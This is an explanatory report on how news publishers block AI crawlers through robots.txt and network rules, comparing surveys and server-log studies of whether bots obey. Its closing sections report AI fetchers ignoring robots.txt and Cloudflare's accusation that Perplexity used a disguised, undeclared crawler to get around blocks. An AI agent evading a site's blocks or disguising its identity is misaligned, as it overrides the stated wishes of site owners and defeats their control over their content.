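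The widest gap is between reputable sites and misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues fetched the current files themselves, from seven locations around the world, and compared the reputable sites with 710 that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as sources of misinformation. Among sites with a readable file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones disallowed at least one AI bot. Popularity does not explain the difference. The two groups had similar blocking rates among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites, but the rates diverged further down the ranking.

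A second experiment by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues complicates their argument that AI models would end up learning from a worse mix of sources. They requested every homepage under an ordinary name and then as ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai, to see which servers refused the AI bots. They found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused ClaudeBot. For anthropic-ai the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%, a much smaller gap than in robots.txt. Protection services that refuse unfamiliar bots by default may be responsible, in which case many of the misinformation sites never made a decision about AI.

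### Any bot, one bot or a share of all bots

The remaining differences come from what each researcher measured. The IPTC tracks 63 bots across about 500 publishers. In late November 2026, 49% of those publishers blocked at least one of the bots, and 38.1% blocked GPTBot. The 49% is 30 points below BuzzStream's 79%, which is based on only six bots. Checking for more bots can only raise the rate, so the difference must come mainly from which publishers each one checked.

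The IPTC also found that half of the publishers in its count block none of the 63 bots, 24% block more than 20, and only 7% block between one and five. Among those that block GPTBot, 86% also block ClaudeBot. Most publishers that block any bots seem to be applying a general policy or someone else's list, since one that judged each bot separately would more likely block a number somewhere in the middle.

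Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* has a much lower headline number, 21% in August 2026, but this is the average share of AI scrapers that each publisher's robots.txt file blocks, not the share of publishers that block AI. Known Agents, which offers site owners an automatically updated robots.txt file, tests the files of 1,000 leading publishers against every AI scraper it knows of. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot would count as a blocker in most surveys but score only a few per cent here if the list of known bots is long. Unless a reader changes the filters, the leaderboard also leaves out sites that block no AI bots and sites that refuse all bots with a wildcard.

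The table puts the main counts side by side, with GPTBot as the common measure.

| Count | Date | Sites | Block at least one AI bot | Block GPTBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | End of 2023 | 149 top news sites, ten countries | – | 48% (any OpenAI bot) |
| Maher | February 2024 | 106 top news sites | 58% | 57% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | About 3,200 reputable news sites | 60% | 52% |
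| BuzzStream | Reported January 2026 | About 87 top UK and US news sites | 82% | 62% |
| FT Strategies | July 2026 | 70 large publishers | 81% | 56% |
| IPTC | November 2026 | About 500 publishers | 49% | 38% |
| AnswerIndex | November 2026 | 6,368 popular sites of all kinds | – | 17% |

Across the three lists of large news publishers, the share blocking GPTBot stayed between 56% and 62% over more than two years, while the share blocking at least one AI bot rose from 58% to about 80%. The rate for a particular company's bot is therefore a better measure of how news sites treat that company than the "any bot" rate.

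MediaPost's *Swatting The Bots* cites a count by the security company ImmuniWeb, which found that 83% of the newspapers and magazines on a list from Encyclopedia Britannica block AI bots. Across all the industries it covered, ImmuniWeb found that Microsoft's Copilot was the most widely blocked AI product, at 34.7% of sites. But only 1.2% of the IPTC's publishers block bingbot, Microsoft's search crawler. ImmuniWeb probably didn't count robots.txt rules the way the others did, so its 83% should not be compared with their figures.

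### What counts as a block

FT Strategies reported its results under several definitions, and the same 70 files give very different rates:

- 66 publishers (94%) restrict an AI crawler in some way, if rules for part of a site and rules inherited from the wildcard group count.
- 60 (86%) have a restriction that names an AI crawler.
- 57 (81%) fully block at least one.
- 39 (56%) fully block GPTBot, and 16 (23%) fully block OAI-SearchBot.

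The 70 are not a representative sample, because FT Strategies chose them to show a range of practices and to include publishers active in public discussions about licensing or crawler access. But every percentage is based on the same list, so the spread from 94% to 23% comes entirely from how blocking is defined.

The first of those definitions is too loose for most purposes. Under it, a newspaper that keeps every bot out of its account pages has an inherited restriction on GPTBot, which doesn't show its attitude to AI. A wildcard rule against the whole site does refuse AI bots, whatever its author intended, and Fletcher counted such rules as blocks. Some of the sites in Mexico and Poland counted as blocking Google's AI crawler had refused all crawlers for years, since before Google-Extended existed. Krantz dealt with the same problem by dropping Google News from the American list because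 it refuses all crawlers. FT Strategies' approach of giving separate totals for named and inherited rules is better than either, because it lets a reader distinguish a decision about AI from an old general rule.

Searching for a bot's name has the opposite weakness, since some sites name a bot to allow it. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* found that one popular site explicitly allows GPTBot for every five that disallow it, and one allows OAI-SearchBot for every two that disallow it. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reported that almost 21% of the top 1,000 websites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025, so the share that blocked it must have been somewhat lower. The difference between naming and blocking matters less for news sites. When reputable sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study named an AI bot, they blocked it completely in 98.4% of cases.

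### Files that a researcher cannot read

The treatment of sites that don't provide their robots.txt file can also change a count substantially, as AnswerIndex showed when it corrected its own census. On 25 November 2026 it requested the file from each of the 10,000 sites and checked the rules for 14 AI bots. At 715 sites the server refused the request with the code 401 or 403. AnswerIndex at first recorded all of them as blocking all 14 bots, and so reported that 25.2% of 7,083 sites blocked GPTBot.

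Four days later AnswerIndex withdrew that figure. It had counted 715 sites that refused to serve their robots.txt files as blocking, but the published standard lets bots treat such sites as open. Removing them left 6,368 sites, and the share blocking GPTBot fell to 16.8%. The share blocking OAI-SearchBot fell proportionally more, from 16.2% to 6.7%, because more than half of the sites counted as blocking it had unreadable files.

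Strictly following the standard would mean counting sites that refused the request as open, as Mehri and colleagues did in their study of start-ups. If AnswerIndex had done so, about 15.1% of the 7,083 sites would have counted as blocking GPTBot. This third figure is based on the same sites and server replies as the other two.

None of the three counts is right about every site, because some sites block bots that their robots.txt files don't fully disallow. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 486 reputable news sites whose servers blocked both ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. About 250 of them, almost 9% of the reputable sites tested, did not fully disallow either bot in robots.txt, so a count of robots.txt rules would wrongly record them as allowing both.

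However, a server that refuses a researcher's program may still admit GPTBot. Les Echos, India Today and Australia's news.com.au all served their robots.txt files to AnswerIndex on 19 November but refused to six days later, and the original method would have counted them as newly blocking all 14 bots. Seven other sites' files became readable again. Of these sites, the Japanese newspaper publisher Chunichi blocked all 14 bots and the other six allowed them all.

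## Why publishers say they block, and who they let in

A robots.txt file contains a publisher's instructions to bots, but not the reasons for them. In its analysis of 70 publishers, FT Strategies acknowledges that similar rules can result from commercial, technical, editorial or legal decisions. Executives have explained their reasons in interviews and at industry events, but many were negotiating with AI companies at the time, or hoping to, and a public refusal is a bargaining move. Their statements are good evidence of the motives they want known, but do little to show that blocking achieves anything.

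### Little traffic in return

Harry Clarkson-Bennett of The Telegraph told BuzzStream that publishers block AI bots because "there's almost no value exchange". He said that chatbots aren't designed to send readers to the sites they draw on, and that AI companies won't pay for the articles that trained their models and don't respect paywalls. Paywalls matter to The Telegraph because most of its revenue comes from subscriptions. Akamai, which sells the paper its network-level blocking, similarly complains in a marketing document that AI bots give readers summaries of the paper's journalism, often without attribution or payment.

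The available figures support the complaint. Cloudflare estimated that in June 2025 OpenAI crawled 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, and Anthropic crawled 73,000. Cloudflare sells bot-blocking tools, and it warns that it may miss some visitors who arrive from apps. But even if it missed nine visitors in ten, OpenAI would have crawled 170 pages for each visitor.

In late 2025, The Atlantic's chief executive, Nick Thompson, explained in Digiday's *Inside The Atlantic’s AI bot blocking strategy* that he and his chief product officer track which AI crawlers visit the site and how many readers and subscribers each company sends back. Most send "almost no traffic". Thompson has no fixed threshold, but he would treat a company that brought 1,000 subscribers differently, since at $80 each they would be worth $80,000. Once The Atlantic has blocked a bot, the block itself may partly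 explain low numbers from that company.

Publishers' treatment of Google is the best evidence that traffic drives their decisions. All 70 publishers in FT Strategies' analysis leave Googlebot at least some access. The American magazine publisher People Inc. blocks AI companies that have no deal with it, and its chief executive, Neil Vogel, would like to keep its articles out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode too. But Google still supplied about 21% of the traffic to its main brands in the second quarter of 2026, down from roughly two-thirds at the peak. Vogel told investors in August that this was enough to justify not blocking Google for now (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). A month earlier he had said that blocking it entirely was "100% on the table".

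Traffic explains less about how publishers treat Google-Extended. Blocking it doesn't affect search, so a publisher concerned only with traffic could block it freely. Clarkson-Bennett suspects that publishers block it less often because Google's other products give them something in return.

A lack of traffic also doesn't fully explain why some publishers block OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT's search crawler. Of the 39 publishers in FT Strategies' analysis that fully block GPTBot, 23 leave OAI-SearchBot some access and 16 fully block it too. Those 16 give up any readers ChatGPT's search might send them, so they presumably want something other than traffic.

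### Scarcity and bargaining power

Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab argues that publishers must block bots if they want to be paid. At the London event in January 2026, as Tobitt reported, he said that "no marketplace has ever been created when things are given away for free". He also argued that it is not too late to start blocking, because chatbots need current pages to keep their answers accurate and their bots have to come back for them.

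A publisher that blocks alone withholds little, since a chatbot can usually find the same news elsewhere. Katsur suggested that publishers "link arms" and block all the bots together, even if only for 72 hours, to show their strength. Competitors who did this could face an antitrust or collusion lawsuit. Katsur called that "a good problem to have", because it would mean the publishers were still in business. Smaller companies may prefer to let others take such risks. In Digiday's *Why some publishers are flipping their position*, an anonymous media chief executive describes their company as a "free rider" that is too small to sue OpenAI.

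Katsur has an interest in the outcome because his organisation is developing a standard, Content Monetisation Protocols, under which AI companies would get articles through controlled interfaces instead of crawling for them. The companies have little reason to adopt it while they can crawl for free. Google, Microsoft and Meta joined a working group on the standard in October 2025, but Katsur said he had heard nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity. Those three had also stayed away from an earlier meeting of more than 80 media executives in New York. In Digiday's *The coalition of the willing (and unable)*, Katsur said the consensus at the meeting was "we have to block them".

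A paid market has begun to form since then. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reported in November that Yahoo had become the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search. But Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, finds that buyers set the price and that data brokers have built an estimated $1 billion business reselling scraped content. Very little of that money reaches newsrooms. Digiday's *Declared ‘good bots,’ mixed-use crawlers, gray scrapers* describes a grey market in scraping much larger than the crawling by bots that identify themselves.

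This is consistent with Katsur's argument, since one would expect low prices if articles remain easy to get. But it shows that blocking the declared bots isn't enough to make articles scarce. Some sales also don't depend on scarcity. The Associated Press announced its deal with OpenAI in July 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPTBot and gave websites a name to block.

Other executives make the more modest claim that obstacles help them in negotiations. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Alphonse Hardel, who runs content licensing at the news agency Reuters, concedes that robots.txt is non-binding but says it is a way to tell AI companies to come and talk. Lindsay Van Kirk, a senior vice president at People Inc., says her aim is "friction". Blocking can slow most scrapers by two seconds, and some have to pay for access to home internet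 connections to get around it, which cuts into their profits.

Thompson argues that publishers lose leverage in negotiations and litigation if they let AI bots in. Jacob Salamon of Trusted Media Brands, another publisher, told Digiday that after a major settlement or ruling, his company could point to its published rates and say AI companies had bypassed them.

The results are mixed. Hardel says friction has led companies to negotiate before, and Reuters has agreements with Microsoft and Meta, though Reuters mainly sells news to other businesses, so AI companies might well have approached it anyway. Several AI companies contacted Thompson after he publicised The Atlantic's policy, but nothing came of the talks.

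### The cost of serving bots

Websites pay to serve pages to bots as well as to people. The Atlantic blocked an AI crawler that tried to recrawl its site 564,000 times in seven days, or almost once a second. Deck reports that bots made around 34% of pageviews on the more than 5,000 randomly chosen websites that Known Agents monitors, over 90 days in the second half of 2026. About 29% of the bots were AI-related. If AI bots made the same share of bot visits, they accounted for about one pageview in ten, and most of the other automated visits came from search engines, archivers and other bots.

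Hardel says that Reuters saves almost enough on serving pages to cover the cost of its bot-blocking vendor. By that account, the savings are useful but hardly a reason to block. Few other publishers seem to have worked out what bots cost them. IAB Tech Lab found that many content owners have "little to no understanding" of what it costs to deliver their content to bots, according to draft guidelines quoted in AdExchanger's *How much are bots costing you*. A robots.txt rule saves money only when the bot obeys it.

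### Publishers that let the bots in

Fox News, The Independent, Politico and four other big sites allowed all 11 bots in BuzzStream's data. Tobitt doesn't say why, and some of these sites may never have decided whether to block them. MarTech's *IAB Tech Lab tackles the growing AI bot problem* reports that many organisations have no formal policy on bots.

Politico's European edition organises its pages under subheadings to make them easier for AI systems to read, according to Digiday's *How 3 publishers are making their sites more/less habitable to AI crawlers*. This suits the edition because it gives some articles away and charges for others. A publisher that depends entirely on subscriptions would have more to lose.

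In autumn 2025, four executives whose companies had been strict about AI crawlers told Digiday they were reconsidering. One said the company's search specialists had noticed more readers arriving from chatbots and had pleaded, "Please don't block these guys". That company was letting search bots through and sending training crawlers to TollBit, a firm that sells AI companies access to publishers' pages. Another executive thought it "self-defeating to block 100% of everything" when the company wants people to see some of what it publishes. None of the four gave traffic figures, so Zhao and Berman's data on visits to newspapers are a better test of whether blocking reduces traffic.

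TollBit's chief executive says that blanket blocking encourages bots to evade detection. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers don't need to trust AI companies to work with them*, argues that it reduces publishers' visibility and that they should use their server logs to verify what bots do.

Le Monde, the French newspaper, lets in bots from companies that pay and fights off others. It has licensing deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta that let their chatbots use its articles in answers. Tobin (2026), in *How Le Monde is 'fiercely defending' journalism from bad bots*, reports that the deals have brought in "significant" new revenue from the AI companies' payments and from new subscribers who arrive through chatbots. She doesn't say how much comes from each, so Le Monde's experience doesn't show what a citation is worth to an unpaid publisher. The newspaper's defences against unwanted bots include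 mazes of decoy pages that waste a scraper's resources.

### Whether licensed partners get in

A licensing deal doesn't guarantee the AI company's bots access to the publisher's website. FT Strategies compared the 70 robots.txt files, which it collected on 14 July 2026, with 48 publicly known commercial relationships. Thirty of these involve AI or AI search, and the rest are Google News Showcase licences and Apple News distribution agreements. FT Strategies describes six of the AI relationships in detail:

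| Publisher | AI company | How the publisher's robots.txt treats the company's bots |
|---|---|---|
| Time | OpenAI | Allows them |
| The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI | Allows them |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | Allows all three partial access |
| Associated Press | OpenAI | Blocks GPTBot; allows the other two partial access |
| USA Today | Meta | Blocks both |
| El País | Perplexity | Blocks PerplexityBot |

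"Partial access" means that a rule blocks only parts of the site, or blocks the whole site with exceptions. Two of the six publishers give their partner full access, two give partial access and two give none. The six are only examples, so these proportions may not hold for all 30.

A publisher can block an AI partner's crawler and still supply its articles through a feed, an archive or an API (an interface that lets one program request data from another). People Inc. is building custom APIs that give its AI partners clean article text with bylines and publishing details. *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes a company executive who says that 90% of an ordinary web page is "junk" to an AI agent. Contracts also differ in what they cover. One may allow articles to be used in live answers but not in training, or include only some of a publisher's titles. FT Strategies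 found that contracts usually define rights by how the AI company may use the content, rather than by the names of its bots.

Sites with the same owner can also differ in which bots they block. Axel Springer, a German media group, licensed its journalism to OpenAI in December 2023. It owns both Politico, which allowed all 11 bots in BuzzStream's data, and Business Insider, which blocked all 11.

An open robots.txt file is equally poor evidence of a deal. In FT Strategies' analysis, 54 of the 70 publishers give OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, at least some access, but the list has only 30 AI relationships, and some of those are with companies other than OpenAI. So at least 24 publishers let the crawler in without a publicly known agreement, though some may have confidential ones.

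Publishers with AI deals still have a reason to support blocking, because a licence is worth less if other companies can take the same articles for free. When Cloudflare began offering to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025, some publishers with AI deals praised it, as did some without, according to Press Gazette's *Major UK and US publishers join forces to block AI scrapers*.

### From blocklists to allowlists

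Most publishers that block AI bots list the ones they don't want. They have to keep adding names, and Known Agents now tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots. A few large publishers have switched to allowlists, which block every bot except those listed. In robots.txt, a publisher can do this by disallowing the whole site under `User-agent: *` and adding a separate group of rules for each approved bot.

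The Atlantic was an early example, in late 2025. It admits OpenAI, with which it has a deal, and admits other AI companies only if they bring in readers or subscribers. People Inc. followed at the beginning of 2026 and enforces its list at the network level. Van Kirk says the number of user-agent names People Inc. blocks rose from roughly 2,100 to over 30,000. An allowlist blocks every bot that isn't on it, whatever the bot is for, so the increase doesn't mean that People Inc. identified 28,000 more AI crawlers.

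Reuters and Time made the change in May 2026, and Digiday reported it in June. Time allows about 70 bots, some of which keep its website running. Reuters allows a bot if it is covered by a licence, brings traffic, or helps the site function or make money, for example by supporting its advertising. Its list includes ChatGPT's user agent and some bots from Amazon, Google, Bing and Yahoo. Reuters said it had seen no fall in traffic, though it had been using the list for only a few weeks. It had spent two years monitoring bots to work out which it could block without losing revenue.

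Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, also switched in May, but the change became public only in November, when Deck reported it. Nolly Evans, Dow Jones's chief development officer, described the new rules as a message to other companies that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us". The Journal's list has more than 60 names, including search engines' crawlers and three OpenAI bots. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with News Corp, which owns Dow Jones.

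The Journal's stricter policy gave OpenAI more access. In BuzzStream's data, the Journal had blocked all of OpenAI's bots, even though the News Corp deal dates from 2024. An allowlist in robots.txt makes such deals easier to see, because the publisher has to name the bots of any partner it lets crawl its site.

Allowlists can shut out useful bots by accident. Van Kirk said People Inc. broke all its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that the syndication services check links before publishing. Losing advertising revenue is a greater risk. Some bots read a file called ads.txt to verify which companies may sell a site's advertising space. An IAB Tech Lab representative told AdExchanger that sites that block indiscriminately eventually lose automated advertising sales because buyers can't check their sellers.

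These risks and the work of maintaining a list may help explain why allowlists remain rare. Only about 2% of the 1,000 publishers in Known Agents' count refuse all bots by default. Several of those are News Corp papers, including The Australian and, in the UK, The Times and The Sun.

### Limits on the Internet Archive

Some publishers have also restricted the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that publishes saved copies of web pages through its Wayback Machine. The designer Nick Heer, quoted by the journalism site Nieman Lab, pointed out that an AI company's bot could obey a newspaper's robots.txt file and still read the newspaper's articles in the Archive.

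The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. were among the first publishers known to have limited the Internet Archive's access. By May 2026, more than 340 local American outlets had done so (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). Many belong to large chains such as McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing, so a few corporate decisions may account for much of the total. heise online's *Fighting AI training* reports that European media are restricting the Archive too.

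The publishers are acting on a suspicion that AI companies scrape their articles through the Archive, but none has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this has happened. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied to them in a Techdirt article titled *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, thought the restrictions were awful but "rational", because AI scraping has broken the informal understanding that made projects like the Archive possible.

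The restrictions could also make blocking harder to study. If a site refuses the Archive's bots at the network level, the Archive can't save new copies of the site's robots.txt file. Researchers such as Fletcher have relied on such copies.

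## What server logs show about whether bots obey

A web server logs the time of each request, the page requested, the internet address the request came from and the name the visiting program gave. To test whether a bot obeys robots.txt, a researcher publishes a rule, waits for the bot to visit, and checks the log for requests that the rule forbids.

Server logs from 2024 and 2025 suggest that the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon stay out of sites whose robots.txt file bans them entirely, and that ByteDance's Bytespider does not. The fetchers that open pages for chatbot users obey the file less often, partly because some of their operators don't promise to follow it.

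### Where logs mislead

Any program can call itself GPTBot, so researchers have to check that a visitor using that name comes from OpenAI. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, compared visitors' IP addresses with the lists AI companies publish. Where a company published no list, they searched for other people's reports of the same bot at similar addresses.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 40 days of traffic to 36 websites run by their university, Duke. They had only anonymised addresses, so they checked for impostors by looking at which network each request came from. If more than 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as probable impostors. Microsoft's network, for example, accounted for 99.76% of the requests in GPTBot's name. They found suspicious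 requests for 18 bots, but most had fewer than five, and Googlebot had 33 out of 9,103. The university's filters may have blocked other impostors before they reached the log. Impostors that ignore robots.txt lower the real bot's measured compliance, so even a crawler that always complies can score slightly below 100%.

A bot may use a stored copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so one that fetches a newly forbidden page may just be following the old version. Some bots check the file far less often than once a day. On three Duke sites whose files didn't change, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers read the file at least once in every week. A publisher that adds a rule may therefore wait well over a day for it to take effect. A bot that never requests the file could be using a copy obtained elsewhere, a possibility that Kim and colleagues raise but couldn't test.

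A low share of requests for robots.txt doesn't prove disobedience. If a bot reads the file once a day and then fetches 999 allowed pages, only 0.1% of its requests are for robots.txt, but it has broken no rule. To show disobedience, a researcher has to compare the bot's other requests with each site's rules.

Bots that don't identify themselves are the hardest to study. The Duke logs contain 19,250 different user-agent names, and only 405 belong to known bots. Most of the others are presumably people's browsers, but a scraper posing as a browser looks much the same. Even a large company's bot can be hard to recognise. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues used the Deep Research feature of Google's Gemini, and their server recorded a visitor called "Google", which matched none of the bots in Google's documentation. Compliance rates cover only bots that identify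 themselves, which are probably better behaved than the rest.

### Which training crawlers complied

Liu and colleagues built two small websites and logged their visitors from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file barred all bots with a wildcard rule, and the other's barred AI bots by name. Nine of the 21 AI crawlers on their list visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed. Bytespider read the file and crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, and the researchers couldn't explain the visit, since nobody had asked ChatGPT about the site.

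In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues changed the robots.txt file of one busy university site every two weeks. The original file disallowed only three minor paths. The second version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third disallowed everything except one folder, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. At the university's request, the third and fourth versions exempted eight bots, most of them search engine crawlers.

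The compliance score is the share of a bot's requests that followed the rule. Bots are always allowed to fetch robots.txt, so a bot that requests only that file scores 100% when the rule bars it from the whole site.

| Bot | Kim and colleagues: one folder open | Kim and colleagues: whole site refused | Liu and colleagues: whole site refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 31% | 100% | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | 100% | 100% | Obeyed |
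| Amazonbot | 100% | 100% | Obeyed |
| CCBot | – | – | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | – | – | Obeyed |
| OAI-SearchBot | – | – | Obeyed |
| Applebot | 44% | 4% | Obeyed |
| PerplexityBot | 90% | 20% | Did not visit |
| Bytespider | 0% | 3% | Disobeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | 13% | 100% | Obeyed when prompted |

GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot obeyed a full refusal in both studies. The evidence for Common Crawl's CCBot and Meta's crawler comes from only one study. The table has no Google training crawler because Google-Extended makes no requests that a server could log.

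Bytespider failed both tests, and none of the three academic studies found a promise from ByteDance that the bot would obey robots.txt. Listing Bytespider there is therefore unlikely to do much to block it.

Applebot's results conflict, perhaps because the files treated Googlebot differently. Apple says Applebot follows Googlebot's rules if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. The Duke file let Googlebot into almost the whole site, while neither of the files that Liu and colleagues used named Googlebot. If this explains the conflict, Applebot was following Apple's policy on the Duke site, though the university had not meant to let it in.

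PerplexityBot's 20% is harder to excuse. Kim and colleagues list Perplexity as not promising that this bot will obey robots.txt, but Liu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both found such a promise. Kim and colleagues may have been thinking of Perplexity-User, the company's other bot, for which it makes no such promise.

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. Across all bot categories, average compliance was 62% for the 30-second delay, 31% for the one-folder rule and 26% for the full refusal. But many bots already left at least 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to, which inflates the 62%. The pattern also doesn't hold for "AI data scrapers", the category that includes training crawlers, which complied more with the full refusal (77%) than with the delay (56%). The 77% would presumably have been higher without Bytespider.

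Neither study used a news site. Liu and colleagues put up pages of basic text and images that nobody had much reason to want, and the university site in the other study doesn't publish new articles every hour as a newspaper does. Still, it is reassuring that the big training crawlers behaved the same way on a busy site and on two obscure ones.

### ChatGPT-User and partial refusals

Cui and colleagues recorded ChatGPT-User disobeying robots.txt. They used the file to bar the bot from one folder of their site, left the rest open, and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in the barred folder. In their log for 28 March 2025, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page. At the time, OpenAI still said the bot would follow the file.

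Other tests from the same period had the opposite result. ChatGPT-User stayed out when Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to visit their sites in November 2024, and its compliance rate was 100% when Duke's robots.txt file refused all access. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that the bot had read a test site's robots.txt and stopped crawling.

The type of rule may explain the difference. In every test that ChatGPT-User passed, the file disallowed the whole site. Cui and colleagues disallowed only one folder. On the Duke site, ChatGPT-User scored 13% when one folder was open and the rest were closed, and GPTBot also did much worse under that rule than under a full ban. OpenAI's bots may have followed full bans more reliably than partial ones in early 2025, but this is an inference from a few tests, and ClaudeBot and Amazonbot had no such trouble. Still, a publisher that closes only its subscriber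 section has reason for caution.

Cui and colleagues also tried to detect violations from ChatGPT's answers. They asked it for current prices and rankings from five sites that restricted ChatGPT-User, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes. It answered correctly 36% to 60% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that it had read the restricted pages, but it could have found the same information on other sites or in a search engine's index. The server log is much stronger evidence, although it records only one visit.

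Bots run by outside companies did worst. ChatGPT users can install apps made by other developers, and some of these apps fetch web pages with their own crawlers. Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 popular apps and found 23 crawlers behind them. Only one consistently read robots.txt and obeyed it. Twenty never requested the file, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly. These apps could still bring a newspaper's articles into ChatGPT even if the newspaper has refused every OpenAI bot.

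Meta used the same two bot names for collecting training data and for answering users' questions, so a publisher couldn't refuse one use and allow the other. Meta's documentation gives its assistant a separate name, Meta-ExternalFetcher, but Liu and colleagues never saw it in their logs.

### Disobedience and exemption

A bot that ignores a publisher's block is disobedient only if its operator has promised to respect such blocks and hasn't withdrawn that promise. Otherwise, the operator's own rules exempt it. The publisher loses control of its pages either way, but only a broken promise is evidence that an AI company can't be trusted to keep its word.

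OpenAI moved ChatGPT-User from the first group to the second when it rewrote its documentation in December 2025. PPC Land credits Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, with spotting the change. The visit that Cui and colleagues logged in March 2025 went against OpenAI's stated policy at the time, but would not go against the current one.

Perplexity and Google also exempt their user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt, while Anthropic promises that Claude-User will obey it. Anthropic also says its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep programs out. It has separate documentation for the browsers it hosts for Claude to use on users' tasks.

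None of the three academic studies reports a result for Claude-User, so they don't test Anthropic's promise about that bot. ClaudeBot's good record is some reason to believe the promise.

TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers, released new figures on fetchers in August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports that in the first half of the year, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed pages. It isn't clear whether this means 15% of the bots or 15% of their visits. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot, from the AI search company You.com, each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them.

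TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to follow robots.txt. OpenAI's current policy exempts ChatGPT-User, and ByteDance seems never to have made such a promise for Bytespider. YouBot is the only one of the three that may have broken a promise. Cui and colleagues recorded a commitment from You.com to follow robots.txt, though Liu and colleagues found no statement either way.

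The absence of other bots from that list doesn't show that they behaved well, because, as PPC Land points out, a bot can only break rules that sites have set. Only 9% of the European sites disallow Claude-User and 13% disallow Perplexity-User, compared with 26% for each in North America.

TollBit also has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells publishers a paywall for bots and sells AI companies licensed access to articles, and both products are more attractive if robots.txt doesn't work. In TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) series, the edition for late 2025 is titled "The Leaky Pipes" and the next is titled "The Bad Bots", which both fit that sales pitch. The edition for the second quarter of 2025 is titled "Good Net Citizens".

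Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports much higher compliance, with bots following robots.txt rules 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. Known Agents has the opposite interest from TollBit, since it sells an automatically updated robots.txt file, which is worth buying only if bots obey it.

Both figures could be right, because the index covers every kind of bot. Crawlers for search engines and search-marketing tools make up over 40% of the bot traffic, while AI assistants, the category that includes ChatGPT-User, make up 3.8%. If assistants broke a rule on 15% of their visits and the index counted all visits equally, they would lower the overall rate by only about 0.6 percentage points. A publisher worried about chatbots can therefore learn very little from the 98.5% figure.

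### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get around blocks. Some of Cloudflare's customers had disallowed PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User in robots.txt and blocked them at the network level, but found that Perplexity could still read their pages.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe a test in which Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, refused all bots in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When they asked Perplexity about the sites, it described their content in detail. They concluded that when Cloudflare blocked a declared crawler, Perplexity sent another that posed as an ordinary browser and used IP addresses outside the company's published range. They estimated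 that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, which stopped crawling whether robots.txt disallowed it or the network blocked it.

Perplexity denied the charge. In iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, the company argued that its assistant visits pages to answer users' questions and that Cloudflare can't tell such an assistant from a malicious scraper. It also claimed that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, an outside service that runs web browsers for AI agents. According to PC Gamer, Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase and suggested that Cloudflare wanted publicity. Montti, in Search Engine Journal, thought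 Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

Perplexity's reply casts doubt on the estimate of 3 to 6 million requests, because Cloudflare had to infer who sent traffic that didn't identify a company. The reply is less convincing about the test sites. Perplexity's answers described pages that were off limits to both of its bots and that no search engine had indexed, so some program must have fetched them for Perplexity, whether or not Perplexity ran it. A user's question may be a reason to ignore robots.txt, but it doesn't justify posing as a browser after a site has blocked the declared bot.

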